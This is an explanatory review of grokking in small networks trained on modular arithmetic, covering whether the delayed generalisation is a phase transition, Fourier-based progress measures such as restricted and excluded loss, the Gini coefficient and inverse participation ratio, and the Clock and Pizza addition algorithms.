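# Order parameters for grokking: which internal measures jump and which change smoothly

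## What grokking is and what would make it a discontinuous change

In grokking, a neural network fits its training examples early but begins to get examples outside the training set right only much later, often within a short stretch of training. Many researchers describe this late change as a phase transition, the physics term for changes such as water boiling or a heated magnet losing its magnetism. But many of the quantities they measure inside the network change gradually before then, while test accuracy stays flat. Whether grokking is discontinuous depends on which quantity is measured, what it is plotted against, and what "discontinuous" could mean for a network of finite size.

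### The delay

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the pattern in *Grokking*, using small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Each task used the complete table of an operation on two symbols. In modular addition, the network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$ and has to output $a+b \bmod p$, the remainder after dividing the sum by $p$. They used $p = 97$, so 50 and 60 give 13. They trained the network on a random fraction of the 9,409 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Every number enters the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 50 comes after 49.

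A network can fit such a training set by memorizing the answers or by learning the rule. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, illustrates this with $p = 5$ and three training pairs: 1+2=3, 1+4=0 and 3+4=2. A lookup table of the three answers and the rule of addition modulo 5 both score perfectly on these pairs, but the table has no entry for 2+4, while the rule gives 1.

The main plot in Power and colleagues shows training on modular division, with half of the table as training data. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely rose above chance before step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only near step 1,000,000. They deliberately made this an extreme case, running ten times their usual number of steps without weight decay (explained below) to show how late generalisation can start. The rise in test accuracy looks like a sudden jump at the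 far right of a logarithmic time axis, but it takes up as much as nine-tenths of the steps in the run.

For addition itself, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with $p = 113$ on 30% of the 12,769 pairs. Training accuracy quickly went to 100%. Test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100%, and this happened consistently over five random initialisations. (An epoch is one pass through the training set. Here it is also one training step, because every update used all the training pairs.)

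The plateau is the period between fitting the training set and generalising. The grokking step is the first step at which test accuracy passes a chosen threshold. Thresholds range from 0.90 to 0.99 across studies, and Zhao warns that moving from 0.95 to 0.99 can change the reported delay.

How long the plateau lasts depends heavily on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues found that when a network learned to compose permutations of five objects, removing one more percentage point of data near a training fraction of 25–30% raised the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40–50%. The time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps throughout. With plenty of data, the training and test curves rise more or less together, so there is no long plateau. Grokking is weaker on data other than operation tables. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports it on images, film reviews and molecules,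 in a slightly non-standard setup.

### What the network outputs and what training changes

For each pair, the addition network outputs 113 numbers, called logits, one per possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the largest logit, and accuracy is the share of pairs it answers correctly. Random guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.9%.

Training uses the cross-entropy loss instead of accuracy. To compute it, we exponentiate each logit and divide by the sum of the exponentials to get probabilities, then take the negative logarithm of the probability on the right answer. A network that spreads its probability evenly over all 113 answers has a loss of $\ln 113$, about 4.7, while one that is confident and right has a loss near zero. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average loss on the training pairs.

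Weight decay also changes the weights, shrinking each one by a small proportion at every step (a tenth of a percent in the run of Nanda and colleagues). This continues after the training loss has fallen close to zero, so the network keeps changing during the plateau even though its training score can no longer improve. The networks of Nanda and colleagues did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. But the division run of Power and colleagues grokked without weight decay, so it can't be necessary in every setup.

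### Waves on the numbers 0 to p−1

Several of the internal measures for this task use Fourier analysis, which rewrites a function as a sum of waves. A function on the numbers 0 to $p-1$ is a list of $p$ values. The discrete Fourier transform expresses that list as a constant plus multiples of $\cos(2\pi kx/p)$ and $\sin(2\pi kx/p)$, where the frequency $k$ is the number of full cycles a wave completes as $x$ runs from 0 to $p$. Frequencies $k$ and $p-k$ describe the same waves, so there are 2 distinct frequencies for $p = 5$ and 56 for $p = 113$.

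Take $p = 5$. The list 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 is the wave $\cos(2\pi x/5)$, so a single frequency describes it completely. The list 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 looks simpler, but it needs every frequency there is:

$$\tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{2}{5}\cos(2\pi x/5) + \tfrac{2}{5}\cos(4\pi x/5).$$

A stored fact about one particular input resembles that spike, so Nanda and colleagues expected a memorising solution to spread over many frequencies.

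Waves suit modular addition because the numbers modulo $p$ sit in a circle, like hours on a clock. A wave of frequency $k$ turns the number $a$ into the angle $2\pi ka/p$, and adding two numbers then means adding two angles. School trigonometry does the rest:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

so a network that has the sines and cosines of $a$ and of $b$ separately can multiply them to get those of $a+b$. It can then give each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$, which equals 1 when $c$ is right and is smaller otherwise.

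With $p = 5$ and the sum 3+4, frequency 1 gives the candidate answers 0 to 4 the scores −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81. Frequency 2 gives them 0.31, −0.81, 1, −0.81 and 0.31. Adding the two sets of scores gives the right answer, 2, a total of 2 and every wrong answer −0.5. For $p = 113$, a single frequency would give the closest wrong answer 0.998 against 1 for the right one, so combining several frequencies helps. Trained networks use a handful, known as the key frequencies.

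### Order parameters and progress measures

An order parameter is a number that is small in one regime of a system and large in another, so it can be used to tell which regime the system is in. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, gives examples from physics, including the density of a fluid and the magnetisation of a magnet, which measures how much its atomic spins line up. A control parameter is a quantity, such as temperature, that the experimenter can change to move the system between regimes. For grokking, the usual control parameters are the training fraction and the strength of weight decay, and the order parameter should separate networks that have memorised from networks that compute the rule.

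Test accuracy formally meets that definition, since it is about 1% in one regime and about 100% in the other. But the change of regime is meant to explain the rise in test accuracy, so the explanation is circular if that rise is also the evidence for the change. Zhao similarly argues that when only test accuracy changes, the transition may be a property of the benchmark. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rules out both test accuracy and training loss as order parameters because neither measures the geometry of the network's internal representations. A useful candidate has to come from inside the network and be computable without the test score.

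Nanda and colleagues use the term "progress measure" for a quantity that can be computed during training and tracks how far the network has come towards its final solution. A progress measure is useful because it moves before test accuracy does, which the definition of an order parameter doesn't require. A number that flipped from 0 to 1 at exactly the grokking step would be a fine order parameter but useless as a progress measure. A number that falls steadily through the plateau can't be used to distinguish runs that grok from runs that never do if it falls just as steadily in both, even though it looks like hidden progress in a plot of one run. Even a good progress measure is not a forecast, and Nanda and colleagues note that they lack any general notion of criticality that would predict when the change will come.

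### Three ways for a quantity to change steeply

Boiling is a first-order transition. As water passes its boiling point at fixed pressure, its density drops from that of the liquid to that of steam without taking any value in between. At the boiling point, the two states can coexist.

A magnet heated with no outside field behaves differently. Its magnetisation shrinks smoothly to zero at a critical temperature, without a jump. This is a continuous transition, and it can be recognised by the susceptibility, which measures how strongly the order parameter responds to a small push and also reflects how much it fluctuates by itself. *Theories of Matter* (2010) states that at the critical point of an ideal, infinitely large magnet, the derivative of the magnetisation with respect to the applied field is infinite. In a finite sample, the susceptibility has a peak instead, and the peak grows without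 limit as the sample grows.

In a crossover, the change can look just as dramatic, but it stays smooth however large the system becomes. The early Universe went through a crossover as it cooled, when a plasma of free quarks and gluons turned into protons, pions and other composite particles. Aoki, Endrődi and colleagues (2008), in *The order of the quantum chromodynamics transition predicted by the standard model*, simulated this change in boxes of different sizes and measured the peak of the susceptibility. In a first-order transition, the height of the peak grows in proportion to the volume, so a box with eight times the volume should have a peak eight times higher. In a continuous transition, it grows as some power of the volume. They found neither kind of growth and concluded that matter had changed its make-up rapidly but without a true phase transition.

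That result matters for grokking because the network's states before and after it are qualitatively very different. A steep curve between two such states is compatible with all three kinds of change.

### Why "discontinuous" needs a limit

Strictly speaking, no finite system has a phase transition. Kadanoff argues that a system's equilibrium properties follow from a sum with one exponential term per configuration, and a finite sum of exponentials is a smooth function of temperature and field, so it can't jump. For example, if the external field on a cold magnet changes slowly from negative to positive, the magnetisation passes gradually through zero when the magnet has few atoms. With more atoms the curve gets steeper until it looks like a jump, but it is truly discontinuous only for infinitely many atoms.

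A neural network is finite too. Each training step changes the weights by a limited amount, so a quantity that depends smoothly on them, such as their overall size, also changes by a limited amount. Accuracy does jump, but in a trivial way. With roughly 8,940 test pairs, it changes in units of one pair, or about 0.01 percentage points, whether or not the network groks. A training run is also a sequence of separate states, so neither "continuous" nor "discontinuous" strictly applies to it.

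These terms get a strict meaning once there is a sequence of ever larger systems, because one can then ask whether the change narrows to a point as the systems grow. In physics it is obvious what to enlarge, but in grokking it isn't, and Zhao observes that the experiments usually don't define a large-system limit. Bi and colleagues propose increasing $p$ while keeping the network fixed. They reject width and parameter count, arguing that changing those means comparing different models instead of larger versions of one task. They also object to the common machine learning practice of fitting an S-shaped curve to a single training run and declaring a transition.

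### Two senses of "jump"

People use the same vocabulary for two kinds of jump. Test accuracy can jump during a single training run, or some property of finished networks can jump as a control parameter changes, as when one compares many networks trained at different training fractions.

*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) examines changes within training runs on addition modulo 97. It treats the training epoch as an inverse temperature and the squared size of the weights as the order parameter. The variance of that order parameter across random initialisations peaks at epoch 118, and average test accuracy rises fastest at epoch 145. The temperature analogy is strained because a physicist sets a temperature and lets the sample settle before measuring, whereas the network is still changing at epoch 118. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026)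 also follows single runs. In a small network learning the exclusive-or function, training and test accuracy both jump at epoch 27, while an effective dimension computed from bursts in the gradients changes gradually. The paper still calls this a phase transition.

Bi and colleagues compare finished runs. Their control parameter is the training fraction, they train 50 networks at each setting, and they measure each one in its final regime. (Their tests favour a genuine transition over a crossover but leave open whether it is first-order or continuous.)

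Neither kind of jump implies the other. If every network above a training fraction of 30% drifted slowly and evenly to the rule, and no network below it ever got there, the finished networks would show a jump but no single run would. If instead every run switched abruptly, at a time that depended smoothly on the training fraction, and all runs ended in the same state, each run would show a jump but the finished networks would not.

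Something like this happens in a real but tiny model that Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. The network squeezes six features into two dimensions and tends to arrange them at the corners of a polygon. They tracked sudden drops in loss during training and, separately, how the Bayesian posterior (the probability distribution over weights given the data) changed as the number of samples grew. Between 600 and 700 samples, the posterior switched from pentagons to hexagons, about where theory predicted, but they never saw a training run make that switch. Training may not get from one arrangement to another if the two are far apart in the space of weights or separated by a high barrier. Chen and colleagues do conjecture that the transitions seen in training have counterparts in the posterior. Their analysis supported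 this for most of the transitions they observed and was inconclusive for two.

In practice, the two senses are hard to measure separately because every run has to stop somewhere. Power and colleagues plotted the best test accuracy that networks reached within 100,000 steps against the training fraction. This compares runs, but a network that would have grokked at step 300,000 counts as a failure. If removing one percentage point of data increases the training time needed by 40–50%, a tenfold larger step budget would move the apparent boundary by about six percentage points. Bi and colleagues stop at 40,000 steps, so the same caution applies to the boundary they find.

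## Fourier measures from reverse-engineered networks

The most specific internal measures of grokking come from networks whose algorithm researchers have worked out. Once they know how a trained network computes modular addition, they can measure how much of that computation was in place at each checkpoint saved during training. Nanda and colleagues did this for the one-layer transformer with $p = 113$ described above.

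### How the network adds

The network stores an embedding, a vector of 128 numbers, for each input symbol. An attention layer with four heads brings information about $a$ and $b$ to the position where the network answers. A layer of 512 neurons follows, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. Two final matrices turn the neurons' outputs into the 113 logits. Nanda and colleagues trained this network for 40,000 epochs with AdamW, a common optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1.

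Write $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ for the angle that goes with frequency $k$. The trained network divides the trigonometry described above among its parts:

1. The embedding turns $a$ and $b$ into $\cos(w_k a)$, $\sin(w_k a)$, $\cos(w_k b)$ and $\sin(w_k b)$ for a few key frequencies $k$.
2. The attention layer and the neurons multiply these waves and combine the products into $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$.
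3. For each candidate answer $c$, the final matrices compute

$$\cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c) = \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

4. The logit for $c$ is a weighted sum of these cosines over the key frequencies.

Step 3 needs no further multiplication of inputs, because $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are fixed numbers that the matrices can hold as weights.

The key frequencies in this run were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and only the right answer scores 1 at all of them. A candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, so the two scores nearly cancel. A candidate that is off by 16 scores high at both (0.99 and 0.96), but its score at frequency 52 is clearly negative.

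### Evidence that the network works this way

Only six of the 56 possible frequencies have a noticeable size in the embedding, and the later layers use five of them. Nanda and colleagues multiplied the two final matrices together into a single map from neurons to logits. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies, reproduce this map with an error below 0.55% of its size. Along those directions, waves in $a+b$ explain between 93% and 98% of the variance in the neurons' outputs. For 433 of the 512 individual neurons, products of sines and cosines at a single frequency explain over 85% of the variance.

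The most compact check uses the logits, 113 for each of 12,769 pairs, or about 1.4 million numbers. A weighted sum of five cosines, with one coefficient for each key frequency, explains 95% of their variance. The remaining 5% seems to be noise, since replacing the real logits with this sum lowers the test loss from $2.4 \cdot 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \cdot 10^{-8}$.

A formula can fit well without describing what the network relies on, so Nanda and colleagues also deleted parts of the computation. Deleting any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss significantly, while deleting any other frequency did not raise it. Keeping only the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' outputs raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.7 that comes from giving every answer equal probability.

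Four more runs from other random starting weights gave the same result, each with three or four key frequencies that differed from run to run. Two-layer networks and networks trained with other primes did too. Networks trained on 60% to 90% of the pairs also learned this algorithm, although they generalised straight away. A finished Fourier solution is therefore a sign that the network has generalised, whether or not there was a plateau first.

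*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) repeats the deletion test on addition modulo 31 in networks trained with a different learning rule, using randomly chosen frequencies as a control. These networks also rely on a small set of input frequencies, though one rule spreads that reliance over more of them. Some networks learn other algorithms, so measures based on this one may not apply to them.

### Restricted loss, excluded loss and the Gini coefficient

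For a fixed candidate answer $c$, the logits form a table with 113 rows for $a$ and 113 columns for $b$. A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites the table as a sum of 12,769 terms, each a wave in $a$ multiplied by a wave in $b$, counting the constant as a wave of frequency 0. Each key frequency contributes four products, such as $\cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b)$, which combine to give $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$. Five key frequencies therefore contribute 20 terms.

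Nanda and colleagues computed the restricted loss from the logits after setting every term to zero except the constant and the 20 key-frequency terms. A low restricted loss means that the key frequencies alone would give the right answers, whatever else is in the logits.

The excluded loss instead removes the key frequencies, keeps everything else, and uses only the training pairs. If memorised answers are spread over many frequencies, removing a few should barely affect a network that has memorised. If the excluded loss is high, the network depends on the Fourier algorithm even for pairs it had previously memorised.

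A simplified training pair illustrates the bookkeeping. Suppose the right answer's logit is 15 higher than every wrong one, so the training loss is $\ln(1 + 112e^{-15})$, or about 0.00003. Part of that lead comes from memorisation and the rest from the key frequencies:

| Lead from memorisation | Lead from key frequencies | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | 4.7 |
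| 10 | 5 | 0.00003 | 0.005 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.00003 | 0.56 | 0.005 |
| 0 | 15 | 0.00003 | 4.7 | 0.00003 |

The training loss is the same in all four rows, even though the network has completely changed how it gets the answer. The other two losses do not change in proportion to this shift. Moving the first five units of lead away from memorisation hardly affects the excluded loss, while moving the last five raises it by about 4. Part of the shape of these curves therefore comes from the loss function.

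The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, needs no loss at all. Here it measures how unequally a weight matrix is spread over the Fourier frequencies. Take the size (norm) of the matrix at each of $n$ frequencies, and sort the sizes from smallest to largest as $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Then

$$G = \frac{\sum_i (2i - n - 1)\,x_i}{n \sum_i x_i}.$$

If all 56 sizes are equal, $G$ is 0. If five are equal and the other 51 are zero, $G$ is $1 - 5/56$, or about 0.91. Nanda and colleagues computed $G$ for the embedding and for the map from neurons to logits.

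### Three phases in one training run

They divided the run into three phases according to how these curves move:

| | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | flat | stays low |
| Test loss | high | flat | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
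| Gini coefficient | nearly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |

("Circuit" is their word for the part of the network that carries out the Fourier algorithm.)

The excluded loss changes earliest and most gradually. It climbs for about 8,000 epochs while the training and test losses stay flat. Over that period, the network gradually replaces memorised answers with computed ones. This is the paper's best evidence that the network progresses steadily during the plateau.

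The restricted loss also starts to fall before the test loss, but its curve bends when the test loss begins to drop, so it isn't entirely smooth through the transition. Nanda and colleagues plotted accuracy using only the key frequencies, and it rises before the full network's accuracy does. The network can therefore generalise before its full test accuracy rises, if one removes the rest of its logits, which on test pairs is noise left over from memorising.

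The Gini coefficient, by contrast, rises sharply during cleanup, together with the drop in test loss. It gives little advance notice, so by the definitions above it is a weak progress measure. Its value as an order parameter is also limited, because it does not reliably separate networks that generalise from those that don't under every kind of training. In generalising networks trained with weight decay, the Gini coefficient of the embedding ended between 0.55 and 0.80. Nanda and colleagues also trained networks with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, in place of weight decay. With half the neurons switched off at a time, the networks reached over 99.95% test accuracy with an embedding coefficient of only 0.20 to 0.26.

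They explain the cleanup phase by weight decay, which favours the Fourier circuit because it solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs. Once the circuit works, the memorised part only adds to the size of the weights, and weight decay removes it. The sum of squared weights fits this account, falling smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup. A run without weight decay fits it too, since the network never grokked and the excluded loss never rose. That run also shows that the excluded loss doesn't climb simply because training goes on. But they show only one such run, and removing weight decay changes much else about training.

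The phase boundaries are specific to this run. All five networks finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but they formed their circuits and cleaned up at different times. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) tracked both losses in 29 runs of a similar transformer on addition modulo 97, and dated grokking to the first step with 95% test accuracy. On average, the restricted loss was halfway through its fall 1,966 steps before that point, and the excluded loss was halfway through its rise 1,026 steps before it.

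Those leads depend partly on the threshold, because test accuracy had reached 82% by 500 steps before grokking. The level of the excluded loss is more informative. At 3,000 steps before grokking, when test accuracy averaged 16%, the excluded loss was already 4.8, slightly worse than the 4.6 that uniform guessing gives for 97 answers. By then, the networks could no longer answer their training pairs without the key frequencies, although they still got most test pairs wrong. The excluded loss later rose above 16, because the logits left after removing those frequencies can strongly favour a wrong answer. This later rise is why its halfway point comes so late.

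### Key frequencies come from the finished network

Both losses are hard to use during training because they require knowing the key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found these from the map from neurons to logits at the end of training, then used them to analyse earlier checkpoints. Someone watching the run at epoch 2,000 would not have known to remove frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and could not have taken the list from an earlier run, because the frequencies depend on the random starting weights.

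A footnote in the paper describes a version of excluded loss that doesn't need the finished network. It computes the loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and takes the largest value. The resulting curves were broadly similar, but this version still requires knowing that the solution will consist of waves.

Yang (2026), in *Where Grokking Happens*, offers more evidence that the relevant frequencies are identifiable early. Yang compares checkpoints just before and just after generalisation in 12 two-block transformers learning addition modulo 47. Each has a matching control network, trained on fewer pairs, that never generalised. Removing selected waves from the output of the first attention layer did more damage after generalisation than before, by 2.8 bits per test example and 1.1 bits per training example. These waves still mattered when Yang chose the frequencies from the checkpoint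 before generalisation. Yang also notes that restricted and excluded loss work on the network's outputs, so they can't locate the change inside the network, and different internal changes could produce the same curves.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) makes the stronger claim that grokking sharpens an algorithm the network already has. It takes networks that have fitted their training data but not generalised, measures the phase of each neuron's main wave (how far the wave is shifted sideways), and builds an idealised network with the same phases. The idealised network gets a substantial share of answers right. The method also works on networks trained with so many wrong labels that they never generalise. One set of these networks scored 0.40%, and their idealised versions scored 95.8%.

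The phases are evidently present early. But the researchers supply the idealised network's clean waves, so its score isn't evidence that the original network could have used them. If the same structure appears in networks that never generalise, we can't use it to determine which regime a network is in.

None of these measures predicts when the transition will happen. The excluded loss shows that a circuit is forming, but it has no known threshold at which test accuracy must rise.

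### The inverse participation ratio

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) studied a simpler network whose weights can be worked out by hand. It has one layer of neurons and no attention, and each neuron squares the weighted sum of its inputs. Gromov trained it on addition modulo 97 by plain gradient descent, without weight decay or any other regularisation, and it still grokked.

In Gromov's solution, each neuron has one frequency $k$ and receives $\cos(w_k a + \varphi_1) + \cos(w_k b + \varphi_2)$, where $w_k$ is now $2\pi k/97$ and $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ are phases. Squaring this sum produces the useful wave $\cos(w_k(a+b) + \varphi_1 + \varphi_2)$, along with unwanted waves in $2a$, $2b$ and $a-b$. The neuron's output weight for candidate $c$ is $\cos(w_k c + \varphi_3)$. If $\varphi_3 = \varphi_1 + \varphi_2$, every neuron contributes a term $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ with no leftover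 phase, and these terms add up at the right answer. The unwanted waves keep random phases and largely cancel when there are enough neurons. Trained networks come close to this solution, including the phase condition.

To track how wave-like the weights become, Gromov borrowed the inverse participation ratio (IPR) from physics, where it measures how localised a wave is. Take the Fourier transform of one neuron's weights and scale the coefficients $\tilde w_\nu$ so that their squared sizes add up to 1. Then

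$$\text{IPR} = \sum_\nu |\tilde w_\nu|^4.$$

If the weights are spread evenly over $p$ frequencies, each squared size is $1/p$ and the IPR is $p \cdot (1/p)^2 = 1/p$, or about 0.01 for $p = 97$. If the weights use only one frequency, the IPR is 1. A layer's IPR is the average over its neurons.

The IPR depends on how frequencies are counted. The usual Fourier transform lists $k$ and $p-k$ separately and splits a cosine equally between them, so a perfect wave has an IPR of 1/2. For $p = 5$, the wave 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 has an IPR of 1/2 and the spike 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 has an IPR of 1/5. Mehendale and Chopra use this count and put unstructured weights at 0.02 to 0.03, whereas *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gives the ideal solution an IPR of 1. IPR curves from different papers can therefore be compared by shape, but possibly not by height.

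The IPR and the Gini coefficient can disagree, because the IPR looks at neurons one at a time while the Gini coefficient looks at a whole matrix. Gromov's solution uses all 48 frequencies, each in different neurons. Every neuron is a pure wave, so the IPR is at its maximum, but the layer as a whole covers the frequencies evenly and its Gini coefficient is near 0. This happens in practice too. Mehendale and Chopra trained networks of Gromov's type and needed about 45 of the 48 frequencies to account for 99% of the first layer's Fourier power. The IPR also ignores phases. If $\varphi_3$ had nothing to do with $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$, the weights would be equally pure waves and the network could not add. (The Fourier fraction, defined in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026), avoids this problem by measuring how much of the neurons' output depends only on $a+b$.)

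### How the IPR changes during training

In a run with AdamW, Gromov saw the IPR rise from the start of training. It grew slowly and steadily at first, then sped up around the time of grokking, without jumping at any point. The fast growth began only after test accuracy had reached 100%, and it continued until the weights were periodic, well after that point. Much of the increase therefore came too late to explain the rise in test accuracy.

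Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, also found that the average IPR never fell during training. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* reports the same for sums of four numbers and for multiplication. In multiplication, the waves are visible only after the numbers are relabelled by their logarithms, which turns products into sums.

Doshi and colleagues also tested what an individual neuron's IPR means. They gave 35% of the training pairs random wrong answers, which a network could fit only by memorising them. Without regularisation, the networks learned both the rule and the wrong answers, and their neurons split into a high-IPR group and a low-IPR group. Removing neurons starting with the lowest IPR destroyed the memorised wrong answers while test accuracy stayed high. Starting with the highest IPR instead lowered test accuracy but left the memorised answers intact. This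 is much stronger evidence than a rise in IPR when the network generalises, because it links the measure to what each neuron does.

The average IPR over neurons is less reliable because it counts every neuron equally, however weak its output. Weight decay and dropout both stopped the networks from memorising wrong answers and raised the IPR. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output, could also stop the memorising, but it hardly changed the distribution of IPRs because the network kept its low-IPR neurons and reduced their output.

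The IPR also fails as an early warning of grokking, because a rise by itself shows only that the network is training. Mehendale and Chopra found that it rose before grokking in nearly every transformer that grokked, but it also rose in all seven that memorised and never grokked. It rose too in all five networks of Gromov's type that they trained on random labels, where there is no rule to find.

### Phases from the loss gradient and weight decay

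He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, tried to explain why neurons end up with a single frequency. At the start, each neuron's weights are a random mixture of all frequencies. Let $\alpha$ be the amplitude of one frequency in the neuron's input weights, $\beta$ its amplitude in the output weights, and $D$ the amount by which the phases miss the condition for adding correctly. While the weights are small, training changes the amplitudes at the rates

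$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D,$$

and $D$ shrinks towards zero. A frequency with twice the amplitude in both layers grows four times as fast, so a small early advantage turns into dominance. Which frequency wins depends on the amplitudes and phases at the start. These equations describe smooth growth that speeds up, with no threshold in them.

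The proofs cover training on the complete table, which leaves no test pairs and so no grokking. For grokking, He and colleagues rely on an experiment with $p = 23$, training on 75% of the pairs with a weight decay of 2. They divide the training into three phases according to the balance between the loss gradient, which enlarges the weights to fit the data better, and weight decay, which shrinks them.

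The loss gradient dominates up to about step 2,200. The network memorises its training pairs, the weights grow quickly, and the IPR already rises substantially. Every frequency in a neuron grows, but at a different speed, which leaves a main wave with a lot of noise around it. In the next phase, the loss gradient and weight decay both matter. The main wave keeps growing while weight decay shrinks the other frequencies, and the test loss drops sharply. By about step 10,000, the training loss is close to zero and its gradient has almost vanished. Weight decay alone then removes the remaining noise, the weights shrink, and test accuracy rises slowly to 100%.

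This account and that of Nanda and colleagues both have three phases, but the phases don't match. In the transformer, the weights shrink during circuit formation while the test loss stays flat, so Nanda and colleagues attributed the circuit's formation to weight decay. In the network of He and colleagues, the waves appear during memorisation, and the weights are still growing when the test loss falls. Gromov's network formed its waves without weight decay, so weight decay can't be their general cause.

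The experiment with $p = 23$ also has a much smaller jump in test accuracy to explain. The network first adds the embeddings of $a$ and $b$, so it gives the same output for 3+8 and 8+3, and memorising one answer makes it get the other right too. With three-quarters of the table as training data, this brings test accuracy to about 70% by the end of memorisation, although the network still fails on every test pair whose mirror image isn't in the training data.

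## What Fourier sparsity shows when several algorithms can form

A high Gini coefficient or inverse participation ratio (IPR) shows that a network works with a few waves, but not how it combines them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two networks on addition modulo 59. The networks' embeddings were equally wave-like, but they added the numbers in different ways.

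One was an ordinary one-layer transformer, similar to the one that Nanda and colleagues analyzed. In the other, Zhong and colleagues replaced the attention weights with constants, so the attention layer could only add up information from $a$ and $b$ in fixed proportions. They trained both on 80% of the pairs to speed up training. This large share probably left little or no plateau, so their results concern the solutions that networks end up with, not the delay before generalization.

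### Two ways to add on a circle

For a frequency $k$, let $w = 2\pi k/59$. They call the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found "Clock". It places $a$ and $b$ on a circle at angles $wa$ and $wb$, multiplies their coordinates to get the point at angle $w(a+b)$, and gives each candidate answer $c$ the logit $\cos(w(a+b-c))$.

Attention can do the multiplication. The network with constant attention lacked that option and learned an algorithm they call "Pizza":

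1. Place $a$ and $b$ on a circle, as in the Clock.
2. Average the two points. Their midpoint is $\cos(w(a-b)/2)$ times the point at the angle $w(a+b)/2$.
3. Double that angle with absolute values, using the approximation $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$. The same trick on axes turned by 45° gives $\sin 2t$.
4. Compare the result with the point at the angle $wc$. The logit is

$$|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

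All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, but some are on opposite sides of the centre. Taking absolute values removes this difference. Absolute values are also easy to compute, because two ReLU neurons can produce $|x|$ as the sum of their outputs, one from $x$ and the other from $-x$.

The two logits differ only in the factor $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$. This factor is 1 when $a = b$ and close to zero when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre, where all the lines meet.

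Take $a = 30$ and $b = 4$, whose sum is 34. The Pizza network used the frequencies 17, 3 and 44. At frequency 17, the two numbers are 177° apart and the factor is 0.027, so this frequency gives every candidate almost the same score. The factor is 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44. If all three frequencies have equal weight, the right answer scores 0.90 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 14 and 54, score 0.82. The margin is only 0.07, whereas it would be 1.06 in a Clock with the same frequencies.

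Zhong and colleagues tested this repair by keeping only some of the circles in the embedding. With one circle, the Pizza network got 32.8% of all pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of $a-b$. With three circles, the Pizza network got 91.4% right and the Clock network got 100%.

The Pizza network had a second way to compensate for its circles' failures. Each of its three main circles had a companion circle at twice the frequency, which contributes $-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c))$ to the logit. For inputs 30 and 4 at frequency 17, the first factor is 0.999, so the companion is strongest where the main circle fails. The companions mattered early in training, but removing them from the finished network lowered its accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that weight decay had pruned the companions' connection to the output. Counting frequencies in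 the embedding would give six circles, although three account for nearly all of the network's accuracy.

### Why restricted loss can't separate them

The restricted loss uses only the constant term and products of two waves with the same key frequency. In a Pizza network, this restriction replaces the factor that depends on $a-b$ with its average over all pairs, $2/\pi$, which leaves the Clock formula at about 64% of its size. A low restricted loss is therefore compatible with both algorithms.

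The share of variance that the Clock formula explains is a weak test for the same reason. *Grokking Can Be Steered* fits Clock cosines to artificial Pizza logits and explains 81% of their variance, which matches the theoretical value of $8/\pi^2$. Fitting the Pizza formula to Clock logits also gives 81%. Telling the two apart therefore requires comparing both fits. In the Pizza network of Zhong and colleagues, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance for each isolated circle, against 75% for the Clock formula. Nanda and colleagues reported that the Clock formula explained 95% in their transformer, which is more than a pure Pizza would allow.

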